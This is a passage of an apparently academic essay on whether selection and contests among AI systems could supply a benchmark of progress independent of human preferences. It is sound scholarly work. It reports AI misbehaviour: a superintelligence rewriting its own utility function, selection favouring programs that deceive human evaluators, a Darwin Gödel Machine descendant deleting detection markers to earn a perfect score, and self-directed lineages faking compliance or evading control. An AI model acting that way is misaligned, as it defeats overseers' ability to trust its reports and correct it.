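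Menezes bases a prediction on the difference between designed and evolved goals. In a designed system, a person builds in the utility function. In an evolved system, the function is implicit and ultimately amounts to persistence, since replicators that succeed keep replicating and the rest disappear. Hunger, boredom and the desire for status evolved as rough guides to this end, and selection removes variations that don't serve it. A designed utility function, or at least the means of consulting it, has to be somewhere in the program, although the designer may think of the function as part of the environment, like the rules of a game. A sufficiently capable program could therefore alter the function or how it is consulted.

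On Menezes's example grid for the sliding puzzle, the best possible score is 98, for a solution in two moves. Suppose the program can also rewrite its utility function so that every arrangement of the tiles scores infinity. No solution can beat that, so the program rewrites the function and leaves the tiles where they are. Menezes concludes that every designed superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually all domains, would eventually do the same and become inert. Human designers could not prevent this, because a superintelligence would by definition find ways around their protections. An evolved superintelligence would remain active, and dangerous, because selection would continue to favour persistence.

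The conclusion depends on which utility function the program uses to evaluate the rewriting. If it uses its present function, and rewriting counts as a move, then rewriting and stopping scores −1, because the grid is left unsolved and the move loses a point. Solving the puzzle scores 98, so the program has a reason to leave its function alone. Only a program that seeks the highest number its utility function will ever output, even after the function has been rewritten, would choose infinity. Some designed systems may work like this, but Menezes doesn't show that all of them must. Even a program with a constant utility function might not stop, because it would be indifferent between all its options, including carrying on.

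Evolution doesn't make individuals immune to this sort of failure either. People who take cocaine get the reward signal without the food or sex it evolved to track. Selection just tends to make such behaviour rarer if it leads to fewer descendants. Developers could do something similar by discarding programs that go inert and keeping variants that don't. Designed systems would then be under selection too, with people doing the selecting.

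Menezes acknowledges that his prediction might not hold. A designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its utility function, and he thinks this becomes more likely the better people protect the function. His argument might also fail if something about conscious beings can't be explained as maximising utility.

His distinction is more useful than his prediction. A designed system might be able to change the standard its designer gave it, but no organism can change the fact that some lineages leave more descendants than others.

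### Whether training is selection

Menezes counts neural networks as designed. He grants that backpropagation, the usual method of working out how to adjust them, is a form of adaptation, but says it lacks the goal of persistence. Others see more selection in training. A network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error, and shifts the weights to reduce it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) interprets the random weights as variation and gradient descent as a strongly directed kind of selection that amplifies helpful patterns. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection, in which a weight configuration's function depends on its role in minimising the loss.

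Gradient descent differs from natural selection in at least two ways. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes would help. Gradient descent also has no population of candidates to choose from. Vié and colleagues write that it moves a single individual, while a genetic algorithm maintains a population.

The second difference matters for Garson's theory. The traditional version assigns functions only to things that reproduce. Garson also includes things that merely last longer than others because of something they do, such as connections between neurons, but this risks including too much. Soft rocks on a beach wear away before hard ones, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson therefore requires a population whose members are of the same type and affect one another's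 chances of lasting or reproducing by using common resources. The patterns of weights inside one network might qualify, since once one pattern has eliminated an error, less error is left to strengthen its rivals, though it is a stretch to call error a resource.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, fits more naturally. Garson already accepts trial and error as a source of functions, as when an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father. Selection between whole networks also fits. Braun replaced his chess network only if a candidate beat it in matches, so he was choosing between two networks for one place.

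Perhaps we don't need to decide whether training is strictly selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who recognises three processes that can set what counts as success for a behaviour: natural selection, contribution to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. If learning from feedback is enough, trained networks have functions even without a Darwinian history.

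Philosophers disagree about what those functions are. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that the immediate function of a large language model is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. By this standard, the model fails when it predicts the wrong token, whatever the text is about. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to identify a function involving the wider world at this stage of training.

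Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can add a benchmark. People rank a language model's outputs by norms that typically include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to score well with the second network. If the finished model states a falsehood, it has failed at something that training shaped it to do, and whether the statement is false depends on the world.

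On a selected-effects view, though, a trained system's function is the behaviour that training reinforced. If the people doing the ranking often preferred confident falsehoods, the model's function would include producing them, even though its developers wanted the truth. Braun's program is a smaller example of the same mismatch. The candidate network with the lower training loss was better by the standard of its training but worse by Braun's own standard, because it played weaker chess. So a trained system's function can differ from its designer's intention, which the original argument overlooks.

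A function is still not the same as a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares AlexNet, a network that learned to label images from correctly labelled examples, with DQN, a reinforcement learning system that learned to play Atari games. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but it pursues no goal, just as a heart pumps blood without pursuing one. DQN never finds out what the correct move was. It observes only how the game score changes, and it estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to

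$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts future rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's current estimate for its best option in the state it has just reached. Suppose a move earns nothing at once but leads to a state worth 10, with γ at 0.9 and a current estimate of 4 for the move. The result is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises. The system thus comes to choose moves for what they lead to, and Butlin regards this as enough to make it an agent with goals. Yet the goal is a high score in a game that people invented, and people chose the score as the reward.

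Training therefore gives AI systems functions, and perhaps goals, much as breeding gives them to farm animals. Simon counted corn and cattle as artefacts because human purposes shaped them, although they also reproduce and undergo selection. A dairy cow's milk yield differs from a zebra's stripes because people chose the criterion for selecting it. People also chose the loss used to train a network, so AI systems would resemble the zebra more closely only if they reproduced without such a criterion.

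### The authority of selection

We can still ask why the zebra's kind of standard should matter more. When Garson calls functions normative, he means only that a trait can fail to perform its function, not that it would be good if the trait succeeded. He mentions a conjecture that psychopathy, or some of its features such as a lack of empathy, gives an advantage as long as it is very rare. If that were true, a lack of empathy could have a biological function, and a psychopath who developed empathy would be malfunctioning in that respect, but we would have no reason to regret it. Sen's question of why fitness should count as an achievement applies to single traits as much as to species.

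Designed systems do have benchmarks, because the purpose a designer had in mind is a fact about the past, just as the history of our ancestors' hearts is. Once we know that a clockmaker built a clock for use at sea, whether it keeps time on a ship doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Another designer would have given a program another goal, just as another history of selection would have given the heart another function. Usually somebody also has a reason to care whether a designed system meets its benchmark.

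The standard set by natural selection is less arbitrary in its origin than a designed goal, because nobody could have chosen it to favour a particular organism. It also applies to all organisms, so biologists can compare the reproductive success of two genotypes in one environment without first asking what each is for, whereas two AI systems from different designers may have no goal in common. But neither feature makes the genotype that reproduces more better in any other way. A developer could closely imitate natural selection's criterion by giving an AI system the goal of leaving as many surviving copies of itself as possible, and nobody would have more reason to want that system than one that played good chess.

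## Would selection among AI systems create a natural benchmark?

AI systems may already be under selection by a criterion that no single person chose. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection. Lineages of models replicate when developers deploy them or use their outputs to train new models, they vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention. If this is right, a lineage that dies out has failed in the same way as a cheetah too slow to catch prey, and anyone can check this by counting copies. Whether that count is a natural benchmark depends on whether selection improves anything and on who or what does the selecting.

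### Growth as a standard

Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), offers a precise measure of how well a lineage fits its environment. Each individual lives for one generation and takes action a with probability f, or action b with probability 1 − f. The environment then favours action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Individuals that took the favoured action leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. All members of a lineage face the same outcome, so the lineage multiplies by mf when the environment favours a and by m(1 − f) when it favours b. Its average growth, in natural logarithms, is

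$$\ln m + p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

which is greatest at f = p. With any other f, the lineage loses

$$p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

in each generation, a loss that Lo and Zhao call growth regret. The table shows what happens over ten generations if p is 0.8, m is 2 and the environment favours action a in exactly eight of the ten.

| f | Growth when a succeeds | Growth when b succeeds | Growth over ten generations | Growth regret |
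|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | × 2.8 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | × 1.4 | × 0.6 | × 5.3 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | × 6.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | × 4.4 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | × 2.0 | × 0 | extinct | infinite |

A lineage that always takes action a has the most offspring on average in any one generation, but it dies out the first time the environment favours b.

Growth regret doesn't refer to human performance or preferences, and it ranks any two lineages in the same environment. However, it depends on p. A lineage with f = 0.4 has no regret while p is 0.4. If p rises to 0.6, its regret becomes 0.081, although the lineage hasn't changed. When its descendants reduce that regret to zero, they fit the new environment exactly as well as their ancestors fitted the old one. Gould's point about the mammoth applies here too, since the measure shows adaptation to current conditions, not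 cumulative progress.

### Three ways of adapting

Lo and Zhao use growth regret to compare how quickly populations recover from such a change. At the start, a small group has the new optimal behaviour and everyone else has the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, neither group changes its behaviour, so the population improves only as the adapted group outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted group also learns and passes on what it has learned, which closes a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning step. The agent decides how many variants of itself to generate, each variant closes a random part of the gap up to some maximum, and an evaluator picks the best.

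A Darwinian population depends on the adapted group. If nobody has the new behaviour at the start, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. A learning population needs no such head start. In the long run it also adapts faster than a Darwinian one if

$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

where Δ is the adapted group's initial growth advantage, which equals the regret of the old behaviour. When p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, λ has to be above about 0.078. Lo and Zhao simulated this change with one individual in 10,000 already adapted. The Darwinian population took 145 generations on average to remove 99 per cent of its regret. The Lamarckian population took 22 generations when λ was 0.10 but 223 when it was 0.01, so slow learning can be worse than plain selection. Search always helps a learning population in this model. With λ at 0.10, one variant per generation cut the time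 from 22 generations to 6.2, even though a variant could close at most half of the gap, and ten variants cut it to 3.9.

The advantage of agent-directed evolution follows partly from the generous assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. Counting in generations also ignores the time spent on testing. If the agent has to test its variants one after another, each extra variant makes the generation longer, and beyond some number the search takes more time than it saves.

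### An evaluator with the wrong target

Suppose that the environment favours action a 80 per cent of the time, but the evaluator's target is f = 0.6, and search and learning aim at that target too. A lineage that starts at f = 0.7 will move to 0.6. Its regret measured against the target falls from 0.023 to zero, while its true regret rises from 0.026 to 0.092. Generating more variants only gets it to 0.6 sooner. More evaluation can't reveal the mistake, because the evaluator rates variants by their distance from 0.6. It would rate a variant at 0.75 below one at 0.65, although the variant at 0.75 would grow faster.

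Reproduction can correct the population because the number of offspring depends on which action the environment favoured. If another lineage has stayed at 0.8, it gains about 9.6 per cent per generation on the misled one. Starting as one individual in 10,000, it would make up half the population after about 100 generations. The better lineage replaces the misled one, which never recovers, so selection could not correct the error if developers had trained every lineage towards 0.6. Correction is also slower when the error is smaller. If the misled lineage's target were 0.78, the better lineage would need about 7,700 generations to reach half the population, although the error would do much less harm in each generation.

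The result also depends on keeping reproduction separate from evaluation. Lo and Zhao assume that the true environment determines who reproduces. If people instead used the evaluator's scores to choose which systems to copy, 0.6 would also be the best behaviour for reproduction. The lineage at 0.8 would shrink by about 10 per cent per generation relative to the one at 0.6, and selection would entrench the error. Reproduction is a check on an evaluator only if something besides the evaluator's scores affects which systems people copy.

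### When AI systems design their successors

Selection doesn't even guarantee that fitness will rise. The average fitness of a population never falls if offspring are exact copies of their parents, according to a theorem due to Ronald Fisher. The rise in each generation equals the variance of fitness divided by its mean. For example, if half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three each, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5. Mutation removes this guarantee, because offspring can be less fit than their parents.

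Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that AI systems will depart much further from exact copying, since a system may design a successor that has little in common with it. He represents the possible programs as an infinite tree, in which each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors and no lineage returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness can fall to zero. Selection can't stop this because there are no alternatives to select from.

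In the long run, selection favours programs with a high lineage exponent, which is Harris's term for the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies in each generation. These programs may not be the best performers of their own generation, because a mediocre program with excellent descendants will eventually have more descendants than an excellent program with poor ones. Engineers have begun to use a similar idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its own evolution with a measure that applies to whole clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants.

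Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only further copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any lineage can reach. Suppose that a program has fitness 3 and that every successor it designs has fitness 2. Without locking, the average drops to 2 and stays there. If one offspring in ten is a locked copy, the average first drops to 2.1, but the locked copies of the original triple in each generation while everything else doubles. After six more generations they are the majority, and after twenty they make up 99.7 per cent of the population, so the average returns to 3. Locking preserves the fitness a lineage has reached but doesn't help it design better programs. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share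 of unfit programs may keep reappearing even with locking.

Fitness can also rise because programs get better at deceiving human evaluators. In another version of the model, fitness is the sum of contributions from genuine capability and from deception, and programs pass on the two traits independently. With locking and limited fitness, both contributions climb to their maximum, but along the way selection can favour deception at the expense of capability. Suppose one program gets 7 from capability and 4 from deception, an honest one gets 10 from capability alone, and both copy themselves exactly. If they start out equally common, the deceptive program will outnumber the honest one by 2.6 to 1 after ten generations. Measured by fitness, the population would have improved, even though its average capability fell.

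Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs by their performance on a well-defined computational task. Someone would still have to choose the task, but no human would judge the results. Programs would therefore gain nothing from deceiving people, though they could still exploit flaws in the scoring.

### Systems that keep their successful variants

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that selects among self-modifying programs. It begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent, which then takes a coding test. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to become parents, but every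 agent in the archive has some chance. The language model stays the same, so only the tools and procedures around it evolve.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, which requires changes to existing software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages. The best agent's line of descent on SWE-bench included two dips in performance, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended it. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive thus serves much the same purpose as Harris's locked copies.

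One part of this process closely resembles natural selection. An agent that can no longer edit code can't produce successors, so it fails by a standard that doesn't depend on any test score. But among agents that can reproduce, the number of descendants depends heavily on a score that people chose. Zhang and colleagues justify the choice by assuming that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. If they are right, the score partly tracks the ability to produce good offspring, which makes it less arbitrary than most designed goals. Some of the improvement also carries over to other tests. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent. This is good evidence of a more general skill, but only in doing work that human programmers want done.

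The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system that controls how variants arise doesn't necessarily control which ones count as successes, and letting it control both would not make the standard more natural. In a separate experiment, which Lo and Zhao cite as a warning, a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such claims.

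AlphaEvolve, another system that Lo and Zhao discuss, applies selection to solutions instead of agents. It uses AI to propose changes to programs for scientific and algorithmic problems, evaluates the results and builds on the successful ones. The person who poses a problem has to decide what counts as a better solution, so the selection is artificial, like the breeding of dairy cows.

### Demand as the environment

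In the market, developers decide how much computing power to give each model, companies decide which models to buy, and users decide which ones to keep using. The number of running copies of each model depends on all these decisions, and nobody sets a single score. This process resembles the evolution of flowers pollinated by bees more than it resembles cattle breeding. People are in the position of the bees, which had no plan for the flowers but still visited some more than others.

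The number of copies, though, largely measures human demand. Suppose two models write equally good code and the owner of one halves its price. That model will probably gain users, although neither model has become more capable. A model might also spread because it comes with software that people already have, or because its answers flatter them. If customers start to prefer short answers, a different model may become the fittest even though none of the models has changed. The number of copies is therefore an anthropocentric standard, even if it involves no human baseline and no test that anyone designed, because the models' environment consists mostly of what people want and can pay for.

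Demand may still be a better measure than a benchmark. A company that buys a coding model will notice if the code passes every test and then breaks in use, and it can cancel its subscription. This kind of independent feedback corrects the population in Lo and Zhao's model. But buyers who choose by benchmark scores supply very little of it, and so do users who can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao draw a similar conclusion about agents' conduct. When people copy and select agents, the behaviour that persists depends on what the selection environment rewards, so an agent that adapts to those rewards will behave well only to the extent that they favour good behaviour.

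### Selection without human control

Fitness would depend less on human demand if AI systems could maintain and copy themselves. In their model of coevolution, Lo and Zhao distinguish aligned AI instances, which spend some of their resources helping people, from self-directed ones, which spend everything on their own replication. Helping the human population as a whole gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals, since a healthier population can support all of them. But copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit many of them at once. If people are more likely to restore the systems that helped them, helping gives a lineage an advantage by acting as insurance against such failures.

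This insurance works only if people can identify accurately enough which systems helped them, and if the lineages depend enough on people for their recovery. If a lineage can restore itself well enough, selection favours no alignment at all, however accurate people are. A growing AI population can have the same effect by spreading limited human help over more and more copies. Penalties for self-directed behaviour don't reliably solve the problem, because if they are too strong and the evaluation is imperfect, systems do better by faking compliance or evading control than by complying.

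Lo and Zhao's results are theoretical and don't establish how close current systems are to that kind of independence. They suggest that selection among AI systems would become a benchmark free of human preferences only as people lost control of the resources those systems need. The number of copies of a system would then depend on things like electricity, hardware and competition from other AI systems, and would be about as independent of our opinions as the success of bacteria is. In some versions of the model, AI lineages keep growing while the human population dies out, which would count as progress if fitness were the standard.

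## Can contests between artificial systems show progress?

Growth-based models compare lineages by how fast they multiply. A direct contest is simpler and needs no human baseline, as in championships between chess programs. But a system's win rate also depends on its opponents, which may be changing too.

### Flat win rates and cycles

Suppose a population of robot predators catches half of the robot prey it meets. Both sides then evolve to move twice as fast. The predators' win rate is still half, although they would now catch most of the prey their ancestors chased. Biologists call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen introduced the comparison in 1973 to explain why species don't seem to get better at avoiding extinction as they evolve. His explanation was that their rivals, predators and parasites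 evolve too.

A flat win rate can also mean that neither side has changed, or that both are cycling through the same strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which takes its place. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new program wins every game against the one it replaces, but the fourth is the same as the first. The game is intransitive, as Sen suspected fitness might be.

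Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 players against each other at this game. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. The best strategy is to choose all three equally often, but the populations didn't settle on it. When one side came to favour paper, the other turned to scissors, the first replied with rock, and so on, with a full cycle about every 40 generations. Both sides kept adapting to their current opponents, but neither improved in the long run. Cartlidge and Bullock call graphs of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless".

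Robots go through similar cycles. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe experiments with populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. The prey could move twice as fast as the predators but could detect them only within half a centimetre, while the predators could see prey a metre away. In one simulated run, the prey evolved to move fast and the predators evolved to intercept them. The predators nearly always caught the prey before reaching a wall, so they lost the ability to avoid walls. The prey then evolved to wait and back away from an approaching predator, but later returned to moving fast, this time along the walls. The predators responded by backing against a wall and waiting for them, and the prey returned to a version of waiting.

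The same problem affects current work with language models. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) evolves a population of agents by merging their prompts, the instructions given to a language model. It scores each agent against its current rivals, but because this score "cannot by itself certify progress", it measures progress with a separate reference score. This works, but it requires someone to choose the reference.

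### Contests across generations

One way to detect cycling is to save old opponents and play them again. Cliff and Miller (1995), in *Tracking the red queen*, introduced this method for simulated pursuers and evaders. The researcher saves the best individual on each side in every generation. After the run, each saved individual plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one, and the researcher plots the results as a grid of shaded cells. If progress was steady, individuals should beat older opponents by wider margins. If the two sides cycled regularly, the grid should have diagonal bands, because an individual beats opponents from a few generations back, loses to somewhat older ones and beats still older ones.

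Real plots are rarely so clear. Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular patchwork like tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken the patchwork as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players that could change their move in response to the opponent's. These players cycled irregularly and produced a patchwork. Cartlidge and Bullock then gave every player the same chance of reproducing, whatever its score, so that the populations drifted at random, and the plot was again a patchwork. A patchwork is hard to reconcile with steady progress, but it doesn't show whether the populations are cycling or drifting.

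Biologists can occasionally stage such contests between living things. National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite* reports on water fleas and parasitic bacteria preserved in pond sediment. As the bacteria adapted to the current fleas, they lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones, and over time they became no better at infecting fleas. But the infections became more harmful, and infected fleas reproduced less and less, which the infection rate alone would not have shown.

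Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano extended Cliff and Miller's method in 1998. In their master tournament, the best individual of each generation also plays opponents from later generations. The number of contests grows with the square of the number of generations. A full tournament for a 500-generation run in Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* would have needed 250,000 contests, so they sampled every tenth generation and played 2,500. Their simulated creatures, made of jointed blocks, competed to get closer to a cube than their opponent. In one run, a population seems to have settled on one type of creature by about generation 120 and changed only marginally after that. In the tournament, some individuals also lost to opponents their ancestors could beat.

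### Local, historical and global progress

Thomas Miconi distinguished three claims that researchers might make on the basis of such contests.

| Type of progress | Opponents against which a population improves | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents | Contests with recent generations |
| Historical | Opponents from its own past | Contests with all earlier generations |
| Global | All possible opponents | Contests with opponents from separate runs or from future generations |

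Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress. In one of Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, robots evolved against the latest champion on the other side. In another, robots also faced earlier champions, kept in an archive called a hall of fame. Miconi and Channon report that the robots with the hall of fame made steadier progress against their ancestors' opponents. Yet when the two sets of robots met, those that had evolved without it sometimes won. Robots can become so specialized against the opponents in an archive that they do badly against others.

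Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, adapted the machine-learning safeguard of testing a system on data not used to train it. They kept populations of 80 predators and 80 prey, and evolved ten robots at a time against ten opponents. After every 100 generations, they tested the old and new robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best. This removed robots that had improved against those ten opponents by getting worse against the rest.

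Simione and Nolfi ran the experiment five times, for 150,000 generations each. A predator's score was the fraction of the trial remaining when it caught the prey, and the prey got the rest, so a catch 40 per cent of the way through gave the predator 0.6 and the prey 0.4. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against their contemporaries but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against their contemporaries and 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. Performance against the final generation's opponents kept improving until generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. When they evolved robots without the filter, they found neither historical nor global progress.

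In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared a version of the filter with three methods that draw opponents from archives. All four produced global progress in the long term, and the filter did best. Archives therefore don't always make robots as narrow as the earlier experiment suggested.

None of these experiments can fully establish "global" progress, because nobody can test a robot against every possible opponent. Opponents from separate runs are the best substitute because they have a different history. But they usually have the same type of body, compete in the same arena and evolve under the same scoring rule, so a robot that beats them all might still lose to a predator with better vision.

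### Counting what persists

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised a way to study evolution without having to score contests. Their evolutionary activity statistics rest on the idea that a component of a system, such as a molecule, a species or a program, is probably useful if it persists while selection could have removed it. The researcher gives each component a counter and increases it at every time step the component exists, either by a fixed amount or by the number of copies.

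Some components persist by luck. The researcher therefore also runs a neutral shadow, which *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes as identical to the original system except that natural selection is turned off. The shadow's activity is an estimate of what would have persisted without selection. If a program has 40, 50 and 60 copies at three successive steps, its activity is the total, 150. If a comparable program in the shadow reaches 105, only the difference of 45 is evidence of adaptation.

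A related statistic measures creativity by counting how many new components pass a threshold of activity in a given period. This can separate cycling from innovation. In rock, paper, scissors, the three strategies' activity counters would keep rising as the cycle repeated, but nothing new would appear after the third strategy. The statistic only works if the researcher recognises a returning strategy as the same component. If the strategy's code has changed slightly, the researcher might record an innovation each time it returns.

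Bedau applied the statistics to several simulated worlds, including Echo and Tierra. In Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory, and no outside rule scores them. None of these worlds matched the fossil record since the Cambrian period. That record belongs in Bedau's highest class, in which new adaptations keep appearing and diversity has no evident limit. According to *Diversity Evolution*, every artificial system researchers had examined by then was either uncreative or bounded, and Bedau had challenged the field to build one that was creative and unbounded.

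Other statistics make simulated worlds look more lifelike. *Models of Extinction* reports that the lifetimes of programs in Tierra and of fossil groups both roughly follow a power law, with many short lifetimes and a few very long ones. A simulation can match this pattern without matching life's capacity to produce new adaptations.

Researchers still use activity statistics. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated world, uses two versions. In the version based on counts, a pattern that holds steady at 50 units of mass for 1,000 steps adds 50,000 to its activity, although nothing has happened. The other, non-neutral activity, counts only increases in a pattern's share of the population, so the same pattern adds nothing.

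The statistics are attractive here because they need no human opponents, tasks or judges. They are evidence that a system keeps adapting, but not that its later components are better than its earlier ones. To compare Tierra with the fossil record, researchers must also decide which group of fossils corresponds to one program.

### The Digital Red Queen experiments

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run an arms race in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Programs called warriors share one computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one still running wins. Warriors can overwrite each other's instructions or their own, so a small change in code can reverse the result of a battle.

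At each moment of a battle, the warriors still running share the points equally. If two warriors compete for two points spread evenly over the battle, and one eliminates the other a quarter of the way through, the winner gets 0.25 points for the first quarter and 1.5 for the rest, while the loser gets 0.25. This scoring rewards warriors for surviving and for eliminating others quickly.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and altered existing ones. Kumar and colleagues sorted warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best of each kind so that the search wouldn't settle too early. They first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, with a separate run of 1,000 steps for each of 294 human-written warriors. Without evolution, a warrior from the model beat only 1.7 per cent of the human-written ones on average. The evolved warriors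 could collectively beat or tie with 96.3 per cent, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average. Most had specialised in beating the opponent they had evolved against.

In the Red Queen version, each round produced a new warrior that had to defeat champions from previous rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 starting warriors and varied how many past champions each new warrior faced. They then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. The average share of human-written warriors that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, whether the champion had evolved against one predecessor or many. One strong champion beat 80 per cent of them outright.

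Longer histories also reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The count fell by 77 per cent when they lengthened the history from one past champion to ten.

The champions of separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human-written warriors, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Sen's objection that success against rivals depends on which rivals happened to exist is weaker if runs with different rivals arrive at the same behaviour. However, the evidence for this is weak because the trend appears only when many runs are combined, and every run used the same language model, which might have made them more alike.

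The rise in generality is better evidence of progress than any number of victories over ancestors, because the champions hadn't evolved against the 317 programs in the test. But people wrote all of those programs. Opponents from separate runs could replace them, as in the robot experiments, though the test would still depend on Core War.

### Elo ratings and their alternatives

Most contests between AI systems end in a rating rather than a grid. The Elo system, which Braun used for his chess program, predicts player A's average score against player B from their ratings R_A and R_B, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, as

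$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is A's actual score, E_A is its expected score, and K controls how fast ratings move. If two players are both rated 1,500 and K is 20, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change them. A rating of 3,000 therefore has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it.

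A single rating per program can't represent a cycle in which each program usually beats the next. Suppose that three programs play a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors, each always choosing a different move, and the favoured move wins 80 per cent of the time. Each program scores 50 per cent overall, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts an even result for every pairing. Then a second copy of scissors enters, which rock usually beats and paper usually loses to. If we fit ratings to all the results, rock ends up 106 points above paper, even though neither program has changed. Elo now predicts that rock will score 65 per cent against paper, but paper still wins four games in five.

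Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed to give each program extra coordinates that represent its style. With one pair of coordinates, u and v, the logarithm of the odds that program i beats program j is

$$r_i - r_j + u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

where r is an ordinary rating on a different scale. If rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and their coordinates lie at three evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1.27, the formula reproduces the 80 per cent results exactly. This multidimensional Elo predicts who will beat whom, but it doesn't put the three programs in order, and there is no order to find.

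Balduzzi and colleagues suggested ranking programs by Nash averaging, which is based on a game where two people each secretly choose a program from the pool and the two programs then play. Each person can mix their choices by assigning a probability to each program. In a Nash equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing only their own mixture. Each program's score is its average result against the equilibrium mixture, and if several mixtures qualify, the most even one is used. With the extra copy of scissors, the mixture is one third rock, one third paper and one sixth each copy of scissors. All four programs score 50 per cent against it, so the copy makes no difference. A fifth program that lost nine games in ten to each of the others would get no weight in the mixture and score 10 per cent.

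Nash averaging still depends on which programs are in the pool. If someone adds a program that beats all the others, the mixture consists of that program alone, and every other program's score depends only on how badly it loses to the new one. Rock could then rank above paper because it loses to the new program less often, even though paper beats rock.

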